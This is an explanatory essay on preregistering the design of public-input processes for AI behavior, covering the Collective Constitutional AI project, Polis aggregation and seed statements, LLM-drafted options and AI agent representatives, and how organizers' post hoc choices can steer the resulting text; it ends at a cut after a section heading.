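# Preregistering the design of public-input processes for AI behavior

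## What is a public-input process for AI behavior, and what would it mean to preregister one?

A public-input process for AI behavior asks members of the public how an AI model should behave and turns their answers into guidance for the model. The questions are usually ones reasonable people disagree about, such as how a chatbot should handle a political controversy or how far it should obey its user. The guidance can be a list of principles for training the model or a change to the document in which the developer describes the behavior it wants. The organizer, who designs and runs the process, may be the developer, an outside institute, or both together.

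Public-input processes for AI behavior are only a few years old. In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that experiments with group decision-making, ran several pilots as part of a program called *Alignment Assemblies*. It worked with OpenAI to rank the AI risks that most concern Americans, with Taiwan's digital ministry to ask how the government should respond to generative AI, and with the AI developer Anthropic to ask about a thousand Americans what principles a model should follow. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that public preferences could enter AI development at many other points too, such as deciding whether to build a system, choosing its training data, and setting its objective. They observe that a small number of people currently make many of the consequential choices centrally.

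Asking the public does not by itself end that concentration, because the organizer still decides whom to invite, which options people see, how to handle duplicate or insulting submissions, and how to turn thousands of votes into a short text. Different decisions can produce different texts from the same public. One remedy, borrowed from medicine and psychology, is preregistration. The organizer publishes those decisions before any input arrives, so that nobody can quietly change them later to favor a result.

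### From a suggestion to a training principle

The easiest way to understand the stages is to follow one idea through them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the project with Anthropic in detail. A few participants in that project thought that an AI should work well for people with disabilities, and their suggestion became a principle that Anthropic used to train a model.

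The organizers of the Anthropic project first worked with a survey company to recruit 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and geography, and they screened out people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI. Other organizers recruit from different groups. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, distinguishes product users, paid study participants, and people who come forward on their own to report something, and argues that the choice among them affects which concerns an organizer hears and how to interpret them. The Anthropic organizers did not match participants on disability, so the idea depended on someone in the sample happening to raise it.

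The option generator is whatever produces the statements or model responses that participants judge. It can be staff, other participants or a language model. In the Anthropic project, the organizers wrote 21 seed statements, and participants could add their own after voting on 30 existing statements (or on all of them, if there were fewer). None of the seed statements mentions disability, so the idea came to a vote only because participants could add statements. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), by contrast, participants ranked four model-written responses to each of a set of prompts that staff had selected.

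The next step is curation, which covers admitting, rejecting, merging and rewording contributions. Participants in the Anthropic project submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults, irrelevant proposals and statements too garbled to understand. Three of the remaining statements concerned disability. One asked that AI be "adaptable, accessible and flexible to people with disabilities", another only that it be accessible to them, and the third that it be understanding of them. A stricter moderator could have removed one or two of these as duplicates.

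Voting took place on Polis, an online platform where people mark each statement "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Participants cast about 38,000 votes. The organizers then needed an aggregation rule, the formula or procedure that turns individual judgments into a collective result, and they chose group-aware consensus. Software first sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted (it found two), then estimates each group's rate of agreement with a statement, and multiplies the rates together:

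GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), taken over all opinion groups g

Because the agreement rates are multiplied, a large group cannot give a statement a high score by itself. Suppose one group is twice the size of the other. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller agree with a statement, it has the support of about 77% of all participants but scores only 0.38. If 75% of each group agree, total support is slightly lower, but the score is 0.56. A simple count of votes would reverse the ranking of these two statements. The organizers kept the statements with the highest scores, including the ones about disability.

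After the voting, three people independently merged statements they thought expressed the same idea, then resolved their differences by consensus. They combined the disability statements into "AI should be understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities." Participants had voted only on the original statements, not on this merged version. The organizers then reworded it as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that is most", as the training method required, and it became number 14 of 75 principles. These changes may have lost some of the meaning. A person who asks for an accessible AI may well be thinking of screen readers or voice control, which a rule for choosing between two written answers can't address.

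In the training method, Constitutional AI, a model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a model then judges which one better fits a given principle. Training on many of these judgments makes the final model more likely to give the favored kind of response, so it does not need to look up the principles during a conversation.

Since that project, Anthropic has replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document, still called a constitution, that explains the reasons for the behavior it wants. The company uses the document at several stages of training, and its model Claude draws on it to write training conversations and rank possible responses. Anthropic also warns that the model's behavior may not always match the text. A document of this kind has no ready-made place for a statement from the public, so whoever writes one in has more latitude than someone filling in a template.

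Public input can also change a developer's written policy. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document of rules and background values, which the company describes as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. After its 2025 survey, OpenAI turned participants' rankings into proposed changes to the Model Spec, reviewed the proposals internally, and adopted some.

### What preregistration would fix

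Preregistration means making a public, time-stamped record of a plan before collecting the data. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that runs a widely used registry, describes it as a way to separate planned from unplanned work, since a researcher cannot fairly test a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it. FORRT, a group that promotes teaching about open and reproducible research, adds in its definition that an independent party typically holds the record, and that the more a plan specifies, the better outsiders can judge what changed afterwards.

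Preregistration often comes up alongside trial registries and registered reports. A trial registry is a public database where sponsors enter each clinical trial before it starts. Since 2005, many leading medical journals have refused to publish unregistered trials, although a registry entry need not include a full analysis plan. A registered report is a study whose plan passes peer review before its results exist. The journal accepts the paper in principle at that point and cannot withdraw the acceptance because the findings are disappointing. According to the Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* page, more than 300 journals have used the format.

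These tools grew up around statistical tests, and the Center for Open Science itself lists research without such tests among the cases that are hard to preregister. A public-input process is largely a case of that kind. Its product is a text, or a ranking that leads to a text, and there may be no hypothesis anywhere in it. What can carry over is the dated commitment. An organizer who preregistered a process would commit to four things:

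- the option generator: who or what writes the statements or responses that participants judge, including any seed statements and, where a language model writes them, which model and with what instructions;
- the curation rules: the grounds for rejecting a contribution, for merging it with another and for changing its wording, and who decides;
- the aggregation rule: the formula, together with any cutoff that separates what goes into the final text from what stays out;
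- the robustness criteria: stated tests of whether the result survives reasonable changes to the pipeline, which is the complete set of design choices from recruiting participants to the final text.

For the disability statements, preregistration would have meant writing down before the vote how similar two statements must be to be merged. It would also have meant naming a test that the resulting principle had to pass. For instance, the organizers might have required that the statements merged into it stay among the top-scoring ones when the software sorts participants into three opinion groups instead of two.

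### A study about a process, or the process itself

Researchers already preregister work on public input to AI, but mostly they register a study *about* a process rather than the process itself. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a project from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 people help divide a budget among AI safety priorities by three different procedures, one of which gave each person an AI representative. The team registered three hypotheses about which procedures participants would find more satisfying and more just. None of the hypotheses concerns which budget should result or how to choose among several possible budgets. *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, a plan filed in a social science registry, similarly describes an experiment on whether AI assistance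 and payments improve the arguments people make in an online debate about mental illness and gun regulation.

Registering a study fixes its hypotheses and how the researchers will test them, while registering a process fixes the choices that produce its output. The two can overlap, because the plan for an experiment normally describes what participants will go through and so records some of the design choices. But a researcher can follow a registered study plan completely and still be free to change the process's output through choices the plan doesn't cover.

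Suppose an organizer registers the prediction that at least 70% of participants will call its process fair. After the votes come in, staff try three cutoffs and two ways of merging statements, then settle on the version of the principles that management likes best. Participants never see the discarded versions, and enough of them rate the process as fair to confirm the prediction. The organizer has followed its registration exactly but has still chosen the result of the process.

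If the organizer had registered the process, the cutoff and the merging rules would have been public before the first vote, and anyone could have compared them with what the staff did. This kind of registration requires no prediction, so the organizer doesn't need to know what the public wants.

Huang and colleagues settled their moderation criteria before the process began, and afterwards released the data and the code behind the constitution. They acknowledge that choosing an aggregation method, merging statements and rewording them all left "researcher degrees of freedom", which are choices that an investigator could defensibly make in more than one way. However, neither they nor OpenAI reports having filed a public plan for the whole pipeline in advance.

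One reason to hesitate before asking organizers to preregister a process is that participants may learn along the way that the organizer asked the wrong question. The case for fixing a process early rests on an old idea about assemblies, which *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) traces back to parliamentary rules of order, that the rules "must be knowable in advance by everyone bound by them". But deliberation, as *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes it, asks citizens to learn, exchange reasons and revise their views. On the online platforms that *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) examines, participants contribute ideas, react to them, see a summary of the reactions and contribute again, so nobody can list the options beforehand. Deliberative polls, which measure opinions before and after a period of discussion, do fix the options, and *AI-Enhanced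 Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that this confines participants to a restricted set of choices. If participants complain on the second day that the options miss the point, an organizer bound by a strict plan has to keep them. Letting the organizer rewrite the options could repair the process, but outsiders might not be able to tell whether the organizer was repairing it or steering it.

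## How much do the organizer's design choices change the result?

The case for preregistration depends partly on how much the design changes the result. If every reasonable design turned the same public's input into roughly the same text, an organizer would gain little by steering the process, and publishing a plan in advance would protect against little. The evidence is uneven. Organizers have described their choices well, but researchers have rarely rerun a real process with one choice changed, and most controlled experiments use simulated participants.

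### The choices behind the Anthropic constitution

The best documented case is still the 2023 project with Anthropic. Huang and colleagues describe their design decisions at length in the 2024 paper, and they write even more frankly about the doubts behind them in an earlier post on Anthropic's website. The table lists the decisions in order, with information on timing from both accounts. Timing matters because someone who has seen the votes may be able to tell which result a choice will favor.

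| Choice | What the organizers did | When they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Recruited 1,002 US adults who had some familiarity with generative AI | Before voting, after pilots without the screening drew off-topic submissions |
| Platform | Used Polis | Before voting, at the last minute |
| Seed statements | Wrote 21, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution | Before voting, after pilots without seeds confused people |
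| Moderation criteria | Cut 1,127 submissions to 275 statements | "Ahead of time" |
| Data cleaning | Removed invalid participants and comments | Removal followed the voting; no date for the criteria |
| Aggregation rule | Ranked statements by group-aware consensus | Not stated |
| Opinion groups | Used Polis's standard method, which returned two | Not stated; the number depends on the votes |
| Cutoff | Took the top statements until they contained 95 ideas, which put the cutoff at 0.723 | No date for the rule; the figure depends on the votes |
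| Merging | Combined duplicate and similar statements by hand | After moderation had left 275 statements |
| Rewording | Turned statements into instructions for training | Not stated |

The sample, the platform and the seeds had to be chosen first for practical reasons. Of the rules for handling submissions and votes, only the moderation criteria clearly date from before the process. None of this suggests that anyone picked a favorable result, and Huang and colleagues give reasons for their decisions and say that they tried to edit as little as possible. But moderation is the only step between the submissions and the final text for which a reader can rule out a post hoc choice.

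The team nearly chose a different platform. Until launch it debated using All Our Ideas, a survey site where people choose between two ideas at a time, and it built a prototype before abandoning the plan. Choices between pairs don't give a rate of agreement for each statement, so the team would also have needed a different aggregation rule.

Even with fixed criteria, the moderators had a good deal of discretion. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated alone, and about a quarter of participants' submissions remained. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything. But that statement also expresses a view on whether an AI should inform on its users, and an AI agent that can send email could do so. Moderators applying the same written criterion today could accept a statement that was excluded in 2023.

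The team based the cutoff on Anthropic's own constitution, which had 58 principles containing, by the team's count, 95 distinct ideas. It took the highest-scoring public statements until they also contained 95. The reasons were practical and unrelated to what the public wanted. The training method had already worked on a text of that length and density, and a similar text made the two resulting models easier to compare. The median statement scored 0.70, so the cutoff fell just above the middle of the list, and moving it slightly in either direction would probably have changed which statements got in. Huang and colleagues mention alternatives, such as matching the 58 principles instead of the 95 ideas, or keeping every statement and weighting the popular ones more heavily in training. They do not report what either would have produced, and they leave sensitivity analyses, which repeat the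 work with different choices, to future research. In remarking on "researcher degrees of freedom", they admit that the choices could have changed the constitution, but they do not estimate by how much.

Merging similar statements also changed how much each idea counted. Ten statements about bias and objectivity became four principles. The team merged them partly so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing each other's versions. But in the 2023 post, Huang and colleagues say that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that they are not sure they made the right tradeoff.

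They are more confident about the seed statements, arguing that these probably made no material difference because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. This argument is about whether seeds influenced other people's contributions. But seeds could also enter the constitution themselves, and at least nine of the 21 did, some almost word for word and others merged with participants' statements. For example, the principle against torture, slavery and cruelty and the principle against threatening or aggressive responses both began as seeds.

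Nine of the 21 seed statements made it into the final text, about as many as expected, since a cutoff just above the median admits slightly under half of all statements. But those nine make up about an eighth of the text, and it is hard to know how many of them participants would have suggested unprompted. Moderators removed duplicates, so when a participant made the same point as a seed, the organizers' wording may have been kept. Five of the nine were among the seven seeds based on Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues later found that the public text and the company's text share roughly half of their concepts, and the organizers had supplied some of that overlap.

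None of the eight seeds the organizers had marked as potentially controversial survived in its original form. Two of them, on whether an AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, failed because the opinion groups disagreed. Group-aware consensus is meant to exclude statements that divide the groups, so choosing that rule largely settled whether the constitution would address contested questions.

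A design choice that changes the constitution's text may not change the model as much. Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two performed about equally on tests of language and mathematics, but the public model showed less social bias on one benchmark. The public constitution includes "Choose the response that is least scary", and when the team requested a very scary story about death, the public model declined while the other model wrote one. This example shows that one statement admitted to the constitution can plausibly alter behavior, but not how often this happens, because the team designed its prompts to bring out differences.

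### When the opinion groups change

The number of opinion groups can change which statements win, because group-aware consensus multiplies one agreement rate per group. Suppose 1,000 people vote on two statements, with 700 people in group A and 300 in group B. Statement X has 90% agreement in A and 70% in B, while statement Y has 78% in each. X leads with a score of 0.63 (0.90 × 0.70), against 0.61 (0.78 × 0.78) for Y.

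Now suppose the software splits B into two equal halves. X has the agreement of 95% of one half and 45% of the other, so the average is still 70%. In each half, 78% agree with Y.

| Statement | Two groups | Score | Three groups | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 × 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Y | 0.78 × 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78 | 0.47 |

The votes are the same before and after the split, with 84% of all participants supporting X and 78% supporting Y. But Y leads after the split, and an organizer who had fixed a cutoff of 0.6 would now admit neither statement instead of both.

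The order changes because the split exposes a disagreement inside group B that the average had hidden. Both scores fall because every extra group adds another factor that is at most 1, so splitting a group can never raise a score. A statement that is equally popular in all groups needs 85% agreement to reach 0.723 with two groups, 90% with three and 94% with five. An organizer could correct for the number of groups by taking the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product for n groups. In the example, X would then fall from 0.79 to 0.73 while Y stayed at 0.78, so both would clear the cutoff but their order would still reverse.

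In the Anthropic project, the organizers added ideas until they reached a target number, rather than setting a cutoff score in advance. If there had been a third opinion group, their constitution would therefore have been about the same length, though its contents might have been different.

Neither grouping is obviously better. The split extends the formula's protection to a smaller group, but with enough splitting, almost anything will have some small group that objects to it. There is also more than one reasonable way to draw the groups. Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map by how they voted, then applies k-means, a standard method that sorts points around a given number of centers. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, note that k-means often creates uneven groups or excludes outliers, and they propose cutting the map into slices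 that hold equal numbers of people. They designed this to assign people to discussion groups, but an organizer could defend using it for scoring too.

The example proves only that regrouping can reverse a ranking. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) provides evidence of how often the number of groups is unstable in practice. It analyzes the published voting records of 119 Polis conversations, each with at least 100 voters and a clear voting period, which together contain almost seven million votes. Polis updates its groups continually as people vote, and each update starts from the previous one, so the final grouping depends partly on earlier groupings. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups for 112 conversations from the final votes alone, keeping the platform's other settings. The number stayed the same in 70 conversations and changed in 42, rising in 33 and falling in 9.

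Gelauff's new numbers show that a programming decision few organizers know about can change the number of groups even when every vote stays the same. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more correct than the old ones. Gelauff also did not recompute group-aware consensus, so we don't know how many of the 42 conversations would have ended with a different list of top statements.

Gelauff advises organizers to run their own analysis on the complete data after voting closes. The grouping would then no longer depend on the path the voting happened to take, but the organizer would have a new choice to make with the votes already known. An organizer could avoid this by specifying the later analysis in advance.

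### Which statements people get to judge

In a large conversation, most participants judge only a fraction of the statements. The average participant in the Anthropic project voted on roughly one in eight of the 275. Gelauff estimates that the median participant completed only 15% of the available statements in open-ended conversations, where new statements kept arriving, against 93% in conversations with a small set. The software chooses what each person sees next, and it normally gives a statement this priority:

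priority = [(1 − p) × (E + 1) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

S is the number of votes so far, a and p are the smoothed shares of "agree" and "pass" votes, and E measures how far the statement lies from the center of the opinion map. The last factor raises the priority of new statements, and its effect shrinks as votes come in. Agreement raises the priority but disagreement does not, so after ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with has 121 times the priority of one that everyone disagreed with, if they lie equally far from the center. A few early passes can also lower a statement's priority so much that hardly anyone sees it again.

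Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug disabled this formula and gave every statement the same priority. An organizer who ran a conversation in 2024 and repeated it with identical settings during that period would have unknowingly shown people a different selection of statements. Gelauff did not measure how this affected the results. The effect on scores may be small, because showing a statement to more people doesn't by itself change the share who agree. But statements that few people see get less reliable scores, and what participants see could also influence which statements they add. Gelauff suggests comparing conversations from the two periods as a natural experiment.

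The organizer influences the result more directly by writing seed statements before voting begins. In Gelauff's collection, organizers wrote a median of 23 seeds, and seeds made up 17.6% of all statements in the median conversation and 77% in the most heavily seeded one. The Anthropic project's 21 seeds made up less than 8% of its moderated statements, which is some evidence that they mattered little there. That argument would be harder to make for a more typical conversation, where seeds are a larger share of the statements.

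Seeds were also less popular, with 70% winning majority agreement compared with 84% of the approved statements that participants wrote. One reason may be that organizers write some seeds to divide opinion, as Anthropic's organizers did. Gelauff also suggests that participants who keep seeing agreeable statements may feel pressure to write agreeable ones themselves. If so, the routing formula would be making the public look more united than it is, but nobody has tested this.

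In about half of the conversations with a known moderation policy, a new statement stayed hidden until the organizer approved it. In the rest, it appeared at once and stayed up unless someone took it down. Across the conversations that Gelauff could classify, moderators rejected about 45% of participants' statements. When they rejected a statement after people had voted on it, those votes no longer counted toward the opinion groups, which excluded roughly 160,000 votes.

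If moderators had mostly removed unpopular opinions, the rejected statements should have drawn more disagreement than others. Gelauff compared 1,212 of them with statements in the same conversation that had equally many votes. Agreement was 9.3 percentage points lower for the rejected statements, but most of the difference came from passes, and the increase in disagreement was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, because people tend to pass on statements that are unclear or off topic. The comparison covers only rejected statements with at least ten votes, so it excludes those that a moderator blocked before anyone else saw them. It also would not reveal whether a moderator had removed statements that participants liked but management did not.

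In 61% of the conversations, the organizer added statements after voting had started, typically nine but in one case 1,247. Some were probably corrections, since Polis does not let organizers edit a statement and they must reject the original and post a replacement to fix even a typo. Gelauff found that 9.8% of the organizers' later statements closely resembled something a participant had written earlier, while only 0.2% resembled something a participant wrote afterwards, as one would expect if organizers were rewriting contributions. But the exported data do not link replacements to originals or show when a moderator acted, so outsiders cannot reliably trace how a statement changed.

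Most of these findings are observational. Nobody randomly assigned organizers to strict or lenient moderation, and a conversation with many seeds may differ from one with few in topic, audience or purpose. The collection also includes only conversations whose records Gelauff could find online, and 22 of the 119 came from a single Slovak organization. The recalculated groups are stronger evidence because Gelauff kept the votes fixed and changed only the calculation.

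### When a language model writes the options

People wrote the statements in all of these conversations. In other processes, including OpenAI's 2025 survey, a language model generates the options, and the organizer influences them by choosing the model and its instructions.

An early example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024. It drafts a statement that a group of people with different opinions might endorse. As *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes it, each member writes an opinion, and a language model then generates candidate statements, for example 32. Another model predicts how each member would rank them, and a simulated election based on those predictions picks a winner. In the experiments, participants ranked the initial statements and criticized the winning one, and the machine used their criticisms to write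 revised versions.

The researchers tested it in 2023 with a sample of 5,734 UK residents. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), people's views also converged more than in discussions without a mediator. So who drafted the text affected both how people rated it and what they thought afterwards. These results don't show how different the statements would have been with another model or another voting rule inside the machine.

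Critics of the system have mostly argued from principle. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Palomo Hernández's argument that a system's training data, optimization target and aggregation method all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. A system that searches for broad agreement will tend to find it, and an organizer who wanted to map the disagreement would have to build a different one.

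A more direct test comes from Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of turning the opinions from ten of the site's deliberations into a single statement. Two other language models judged, for each agent, whether a statement represented its user better than a baseline statement did. They also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). The table gives five of the ten methods. Schulze and Bradley-Terry both combine rankings. Schulze is a voting rule based on head-to-head contests between options, while Bradley-Terry estimates each option's strength from how often it beats the others.

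| Method | Wins against baseline (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes the statement (baseline) | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| The same, with instructions to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Agents write and rank statements, Schulze | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Agents write and rank statements, Bradley-Terry | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
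| One model writes 15 statements, agents rank them, Bradley-Terry | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |

Replacing the Schulze voting formula with Bradley-Terry hardly changed the result, but changing who wrote the options changed it a lot. When a single model wrote them instead of the agents, with Bradley-Terry used in both cases, the win rate fell from 57% to 24% under one judge and from 88% to 36% under the other. This comparison is imperfect because the agents had written and ranked their statements over several weeks. Changing only the instructions roughly doubled the actionability score. On this evidence, it is more important for an organizer to publish the prompt than the voting formula.

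On how well it represented people, the more specific statement lost to the baseline in most comparisons under the GPT judge but won in most under the Claude judge, so an organizer could support either conclusion by choosing the judge. The scoring instructions also mattered. With an earlier version, the Claude judge gave 95% of statements the same actionability score, and Low and colleagues had to rewrite the scale. The comparison shows large effects on the text as scored by language models, but it covers only ten deliberations and does not show which statement the users themselves would have chosen.

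### When a language model speaks for the participant

On Habermolt, a language model also writes opinions on participants' behalf. An agent can write its user's opinion from a stored profile, or it can interview the user about the topic first. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions from stored profiles averaged 0.745 and those from interviews 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 profile-based opinions began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Users could correct what their agent wrote, but only 8 of 91 did. An organizer who skips the interview may therefore collect opinions that reflect the model's tendencies more than the public's views, and mistake their similarity for consensus. The evidence is thin, since only 33 opinions came from interviews and the people who completed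 one may differ from those who didn't.

Anthis and colleagues ran the largest experiments on how such agents affect a group's decision. In their first 1,000 simulated deliberations, agents wrote rules for governing swarms of AI agents. The simulated people were satisfied almost at once, and each deliberation ended at the earliest possible round. To get lasting disagreement, the researchers instead had agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another. An organizer faces the same choice of format, and asking for a budget is likely to reveal more conflict than asking for a statement of principles.

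Their main experiment comprised 5,947 simulated deliberations about budgets. Each agent represented an invented person, and the researchers randomly varied six things, including how long its messages were, how cooperative it was and when it spoke. They measured influence by how close the group's final budget came to the one that the person had wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the absolute differences across the four priorities)

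If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group divides it equally, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, and the similarity is 80.

Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their person's preferences in numbers or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than the others, and those on Mistral Large had less. Whether an agent argued with logic or with personal stories made no significant difference.

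A second experiment of 6,000 deliberations, using only Google's Gemini models, shows roughly how large these effects are. On average, a person's preferred budget was 6.2 points closer to their own group's result than to the results of groups they had not joined, which is roughly the effect of having an agent in the group. Each additional ten words per message added 0.36 points, so going from the shortest setting to the longest added about 3.4 points, more than half the effect of having an agent in the group. Stating preferences in numbers added 2.5 points, and speaking last instead of first added 1.8. The gap between the most and least influential Gemini models was 1.3 points.

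An organizer could set many of these factors, for instance with a word limit or a rotating order of speakers. Because the researchers randomized them, the differences are causal effects within the simulation. But these are effects on each agent's influence over the outcome. If every agent writes longer messages, the advantages may cancel out and leave the group's budget much the same.

In the preregistered study with 746 people, the choice of procedure changed how satisfied people were and, slightly, what budget they preferred, but the study leaves open whether it would lead a real group to a different budget. Each person discussed a budget directly with AI agents, sent an agent to speak for them, and gave an interview to a single AI that then wrote the policy. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single AI. People's preferred budgets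 shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points in direct discussion and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them, a small but statistically significant difference. No participant deliberated with another human, and Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that the simple budget task makes it hard to detect changes in the group's collective decision.

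## Why does it matter whether a choice is made before or after the input is seen?

An organizer who sets a cutoff after the vote can check which statements it will exclude. The argument for committing early is that the organizer cannot yet know this, and that argument applies to honest organizers as well as dishonest ones.

### The garden of forking paths

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains how honest researchers in psychology can mislead themselves. It writes T for a statistical test, y for the data and φ for the researcher's choices, such as whom to exclude and which groups to compare. A researcher who fixes φ before seeing the data computes T(y; φ). One who "fishes" tries many values of φ and reports the best result. In a third case, the researcher runs only one test but would have run a different one if the data had been different, so the choices depend on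 the data and the test is T(y; φ(y)). Gelman and Loken think this third case is common, and that researchers who do it hear any criticism as an accusation of fishing.

Gelman and Loken discuss a 2013 study which reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. The researchers combined the two colors, but a pattern in red alone or pink alone would also have fit their theory. They counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days, while a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. The first study also dropped 31% of participants for giving imprecise or uncertain answers. Each decision is defensible, and Gelman and Loken write that to the person making it, "whatever route you take seems predetermined". But a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong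 if there were no real effect, depends on what the researcher would have done with other data.

The same thing can happen in a public-input process. Suppose staff hope a statement about privacy will make it into the final text, but it narrowly misses the cutoff. They look into it, discover that one opinion group consists mostly of outliers, and regroup the voters. The statement then passes. If it had passed the first time, nobody would have looked at the groups.

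Suppose a statement that staff want to pass has a 50% chance of passing at first (the numbers here are invented). When it fails, half the time staff find a good reason to redo the analysis, and it then passes in 40% of cases. Its overall chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 60%, while a statement that staff don't care about stays at 50%. The gap arises even though every correction was justified, because staff looked for errors only when the result disappointed them.

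### How much freedom a few choices give

An organizer who does fish can do much better than 60%. Suppose there are k defensible pipelines, and each independently has probability p of producing the result the organizer prefers. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2 and k = 10, this probability is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. An organizer with a one-in-five chance of getting the preferred result from any single pipeline can therefore usually get it by trying ten. Two ways of grouping voters and five cutoffs already give ten pipelines.

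However, those ten pipelines would not be independent, because they all process the same votes. If a statement is unpopular with everyone, no regrouping will save it. A simple way to model this is to suppose that with probability r all the pipelines give the same answer, and otherwise they behave independently. The correlation between any two pipelines is then r, and the formula becomes

P(at least one succeeds) = r × p + (1 − r) × [1 − (1 − p)^k]

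| Pipelines tried (p = 0.2) | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 44% | 25% |
| 10 | 89% | 55% | 27% |
| 20 | 99% | 59% | 28% |

Other kinds of dependence would give somewhat different numbers, but when pipelines are strongly correlated, trying more of them gains the organizer little. Correlation probably varies a lot by type of choice, since in the Habermolt comparison the voting formula mattered far less than who wrote the options. Once people have voted, an organizer can still swap formulas but can't change the options without asking everyone again. So the choices left at the end may be the more correlated ones, and 89% is probably too high for a typical process. Researchers have rerun too few real processes to estimate how much too high it is.

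When language models replace human participants, it is easy to rerun an entire experiment. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much the results can vary between versions of the same experiment. The experiment tested whether language models exhibit anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate toward a number one has just seen. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 specifications. For each one, Vaccaro computed an index that is zero when the anchor has no effect and typically 0.3 to 0.6 in humans.

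The index ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Depending on which specifications were reported, a researcher could conclude that language models anchor as people do, don't anchor, or do the opposite. The researcher could even pick three models from different companies that showed the same result, out of a larger set, and present their agreement as a robustness check.

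Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models anchor. The simulation also overstates the problem a little. Some of the things that varied, such as the question and the distance of the anchor, might change the true size of the effect, so two researchers who asked different questions and got different answers could both be right. But the simulation is still a fair warning for any process in which language models write the options or speak for participants, because staff could rerun the entire process overnight until they liked the result.

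### Where the analogy with science breaks down

A clinical trial estimates an effect that exists whatever analysis the researchers choose. If a drug lowers blood pressure by five points, an estimate of ten is wrong. It is less clear what would make the result of a public-input process wrong. In the earlier example of two statements, one led when the software found two opinion groups and the other led when it found three, and neither was the public's true choice.

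Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, also point out that when language models debate a problem with a checkable answer, their agreement is evidence that they are right, but that deliberation has no such answer. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, raises a similar doubt even about polls. A measurement needs something real to measure, and the share of people who "would vote" for a candidate today is much less real than a count of ballots.

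A public-input process makes some factual claims, such as that 75% of participants agreed with a statement, and an organizer who says that Americans in general agree can be wrong in the ordinary statistical way. But for the text as a whole, the 89% represents the organizer's power over the outcome, not a rate of false findings. Participants think their votes determine the text, but the organizer's wishes partly determine it too, and nobody can see how much. A useful test is whether an organizer with the opposite preferences, given the same votes and an equally defensible pipeline, would have published something different. If so, the organizer's preferences influenced the text and may have decided the outcome.

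Making choices after seeing the input is in one respect a worse problem for public-input processes than for science, where a false finding can eventually fail to replicate. Gelman and Loken describe a team that found a large, statistically significant effect, then repeated the study with a fixed plan and so many participants that it should have found the effect again more than 99% of the time, but did not. A second public-input process that produced a different text would not refute the first in the same way, and the developer might already have trained a model on the first text.

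In one respect, an organizer who makes choices after seeing the input has a better defense than a scientist who does the same. Gelman and Loken imagine a researcher replying that the analysis would naturally have been different with different data, because a paper should report what was found. They sympathize, but say that such a researcher has to give up the p-value. An organizer usually has no p-value to give up, and can argue that the rules *should* depend on what people said. For example, criteria for merging submissions that suit short slogans may be useless if participants write paragraphs. That argument seems right to me, but outsiders can't easily tell whether staff changed a rule to fit the input or to fit their own preferences.

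### When an early commitment helps

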